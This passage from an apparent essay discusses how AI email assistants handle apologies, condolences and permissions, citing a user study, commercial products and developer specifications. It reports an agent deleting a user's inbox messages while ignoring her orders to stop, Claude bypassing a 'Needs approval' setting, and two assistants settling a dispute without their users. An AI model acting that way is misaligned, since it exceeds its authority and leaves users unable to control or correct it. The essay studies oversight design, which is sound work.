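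This gives Nadia what she needs to take over. Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if she has the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. A notification after the email has gone out comes too late for Nadia to intervene, and a one-line preview doesn't tell her enough to understand the situation. They also warn that records kept for accountability can become surveillance. A file of every apology the assistant withheld would list everything Nadia might be sorry for, so the assistant should delete these notes once she has dealt with them, unless there is a specific reason to keep one.

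### Eighteen caught, two missed

No detector will recognise every such act. If 20 of every 1,000 messages contained one, a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would miss 2 and wrongly flag 49.

> Caught: 90% of 20 = 18
>
> Missed: 20 − 18 = 2
>
> Needless interruptions: 5% of 980 = 49

Nadia receives 67 interruptions, and 18 of them are worth having. The detector gives mostly false warnings because the acts are rare, even though it sounds accurate. After a week or two, she will probably approve things without reading them.

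Making the detector more sensitive reduces the misses at a price. Say a more sensitive setting catches 19 of the 20 but flags 15 per cent of harmless messages. Needless interruptions rise from 49 to 147, so Nadia puts up with 98 more of them to catch one more act. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the act. If *p* is the probability that a message contains one, the assistant should interrupt when

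> *p* > cost of a needless interruption ÷ (cost of a needless interruption + cost of a miss)

Suppose an interruption takes one minute. If the assistant wrongly agrees to a coffee, and Nadia needs four minutes to rearrange it, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If it wrongly admits fault to a client, and sorting that out takes 199 minutes, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 199), or 0.5 per cent. Not every loss can be measured in minutes, but the calculation shows why different acts need different thresholds.

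| Act | Sensible setting |
|---|---|
| "No worries", "thanks for the slides" | Don't interrupt |
| Agreeing a date or a payment | Interrupt if it falls outside limits set in advance |
| Condolences | Interrupt unless the user has seen the news and decided to respond |
| Apologising for a real wrong, or forgiving one | Interrupt on slight suspicion |
| Consenting to sex, swearing an oath, voting | Never perform, whatever the probability |

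The last row is a fixed rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally prefers good judgement to rules. But it says clear rules make most sense where errors are so costly that predictability becomes critical, as they are in these acts.

When an assistant fails to recognise such an act, it also harms the recipient. Nadia might accept a few false apologies a year in exchange for some peace, but those apologies would mislead Tom and Priya. Developers therefore have a reason to set a minimum level of caution that users cannot switch off.

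Asking the user only when the detector is unsure helps modestly. Yan simulated a rule that blocked a whole category of tools, and the language model's labels let through 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Referring low-confidence cases to the user cut this to 11 per cent but raised needless stops from 4 to 7 per cent. Most of the errors remained because the model had been confident about them.

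### When people write their own rules

One remedy is to let users decide in advance what their assistants may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

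Some participants approved or denied every action. For others, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The rest set rules beforehand, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
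|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. They still felt as much in control as everyone else.

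The comparison is imperfect because people who wrote "never" blocked some actions without seeing a question, so the remaining questions went to more permissive people, which would raise the approval rate. But that doesn't explain why 60 per cent of all unrequested actions went ahead in this group, against 40 per cent among people who approved each action. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, though the result was similar among the 94 participants from the original random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved everything remained reliable.

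Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who sees an offer of travel insurance for $12 may decide that she wants it. Likewise, if Nadia reads an apology she never asked for and finds that she means it, she can adopt it as her own. But designers should worry about how quickly participants answered and how easily they changed their minds. Participants who wrote rules spent about nine seconds on each question, which is long enough to approve a $35 taxi but not to read a 60-word apology and consider whether it is true. Their own rules also sent back to them 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of these.

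So the assistant would do better to ask for whatever is missing from the apology, using a question the user can't answer by reflex, such as "What did you know about the testing in March?" It should not ask "Send this apology?" with a button for yes.

Yan suggests that an assistant could also learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. This would suit messages about delivery dates but not apologies, because Nadia may have meant her last ten apologies and still not be sorry this time. Another suggestion is a short countdown that lets a reversible action go ahead unless the user cancels it. For an apology this is worse than an approval button, since the message would be sent even if Nadia were out of the room.

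### How current assistants ask for permission

Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). The products change quickly, so some details may already be out of date.

| Product | How it handled permission |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that needed permission, with no way to approve in advance |
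| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude chatbot | Offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", but sometimes skipped the question under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to files, and kept that access whenever the user reopened an old session |
| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automatic reviewer that covered every tool in the session |

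Michael and Roesner conclude that users mostly had to choose between constant questions and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval", and then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. The setting did not do what its label said. This matters even though creating a draft is harmless and often the right way to hand a message back, because a user who relies on "Needs approval" to stop her assistant apologising needs it to work every time.

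Telling an assistant to ask first may not work. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her instructions to stop. For the most serious acts, separate software should hold the message until the user releases it, so that the safeguard does not depend on the model following instructions.

All these settings are limited because they govern tools rather than speech acts. Permission to send email covers both "The review starts at ten" and "I forgive you". Similarly, Yan's category of sending or publishing information included both a reply to a dinner invitation, which is a small promise, and a public post about the user's travels. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards. Users need that option when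 they find they have permitted too much.

### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "principal" for anyone whose instructions Claude should follow, namely Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users. If Nadia's assistant runs on Claude, she is a principal in this sense too, whereas Tom and Priya are "non-principals". Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards non-principals without representing their interests. Claude should also treat instructions inside an email as information, so if Priya writes "please confirm the refund by return", Claude learns what she wants but has no duty to do it.

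Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. They rule out even white lies, such as saying you love a gift you dislike. So Claude could not tell Tom in its own name that Nadia was sorry about his father if she hadn't heard the news. The rule applies less clearly to an email signed "Nadia", because its sentences are supposed to be hers. The natural reading is that Claude may draft such sentences for Nadia but may not send them as hers unless she has adopted them. Anthropic's passages on third parties don't spell this out. They use translation and negotiation as examples, and don't distinguish between negotiating a price and making an apology.

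OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) came closer to the subject. If a user was having difficulties with a peer, the assistant could offer advice but should "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own initiative. OpenAI also required the assistant to agree with the user on what it may do, and to stay within those limits even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest. It listed sending an email, along with spending money and deleting files, as a side effect to minimise. It also recognised that too many trivial requests for confirmation teach people to confirm everything. These rules would have stopped an assistant from apologising to Tom unasked. But they gave little guidance about a user who tells her assistant to answer all her email, because they depended on whether the user had requested the message.

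OpenAI published its latest revision of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values behind the new version are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Agency includes strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and care includes following relevant social norms. Both seem to be reasons to hand an apology back, since people generally expect an offender to make her own. But a model could just as easily treat faithfulness to intent as a reason to send the apology Nadia would probably have wanted.

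Worked examples would settle such conflicts better than general values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An email that asks for a date, a refund, an apology and a photograph would be a good example for either company to use.

### When the user insists

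Suppose Nadia lands, reads the note and types, "Just say yes to everything and apologise." It is her correspondence. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and purview, without lecturing her or checking in more than necessary. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI likewise wanted the assistant to push back politely and then respect the user's final decision.

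In most cases she supplies what was missing when she insists. She consents to the photograph for herself when she says yes, though not for Tom. She authorises the refund when she agrees to it, provided the company lets her. If she adds that she is sorry she told Priya the add-on had been tested when she hadn't checked, the assistant can word this politely and send it, because she has decided what to apologise for.

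Nadia's instruction is harder to follow if she adds nothing. The assistant could ask her, "What should I say you're sorry for?" If she replies "I don't know, make something up", the assistant should decline. A made-up account would not be her apology, and it would deceive Priya, which Nadia has no right to authorise. The assistant loses little by declining, because it could never apologise for her. It could offer to tell Priya that Nadia has read her email and agreed to the refund, which would be true.

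An assistant has less reason to refuse when delegating the act would make it worth less but still valid. Suppose Nadia knows that Tom's father has died and asks the assistant to write three kind lines and send them without showing her. Tom would get a poor condolence, but people have always been free to send poor ones. The assistant might mention once that a sentence of her own would mean more to him. It should then write the lines without inventing memories or claiming that she has thought of little else.

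Someone may also have a good reason for not wanting to see a message. A woman who has left a violent partner may want her assistant to handle all his emails about collecting his belongings. The assistant can arrange a time within the limits she has set, and it need not show her his demands for an apology. But it should not make peace with him on her behalf, and she probably chose this arrangement so that no one would make peace with him.

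An assistant that declines should say so openly. Askell and Carlsmith say it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which need not always explain a refusal but must not quietly do a worse job. If an assistant disapproved of Nadia's apology and deliberately wrote a feeble one, it would harm both her and Priya. In Nadia's case, the assistant should also explain why it is declining, so that she can make the apology herself.

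### When the other side is also an AI

Priya may not have written her email either. Her assistant may have noticed the failed payments, looked up the price of the add-on and written a complaint while she was asleep. Nadia's assistant can safely exchange facts with Priya's assistant, and the two can arrange a call within limits their users have set. Anthropic expects Claude to be courteous to another person's AI agent, not to take instructions from it, and to be wary if it behaves adversarially.

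Trouble starts when both assistants push to resolve the dispute. Nadia's apologises, Priya's replies that all is forgiven, and both mark it as closed. Neither woman has apologised or forgiven the other, and Priya may have lost her chance to ask for the refund. If they meet the following week, each may discover that she has supposedly made peace. This is a small example of agents settling between themselves what their users should decide, which Sunehag warns about.

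A reasonable practice would be for each assistant to state whether a person has seen the message it is answering and whether a person has approved the one it is sending. Nadia could then see from a single line whether Priya herself is asking for an apology. That line isn't proof, because an assistant could be wrong about what its user has approved, so Nadia should ring Priya about anything expensive or hard to undo.

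Two cautious assistants can also fail by waiting. Priya's assistant may hold back her answer until Nadia apologises, while Nadia's sends a holding reply to each reminder. An assistant should send only one holding reply per request, then press its own user to act instead of writing to the other assistant again. If Nadia has ignored the note for two days, her assistant should show it to her again and list the photograph and the refund, which she can settle in a minute, separately from the apology.
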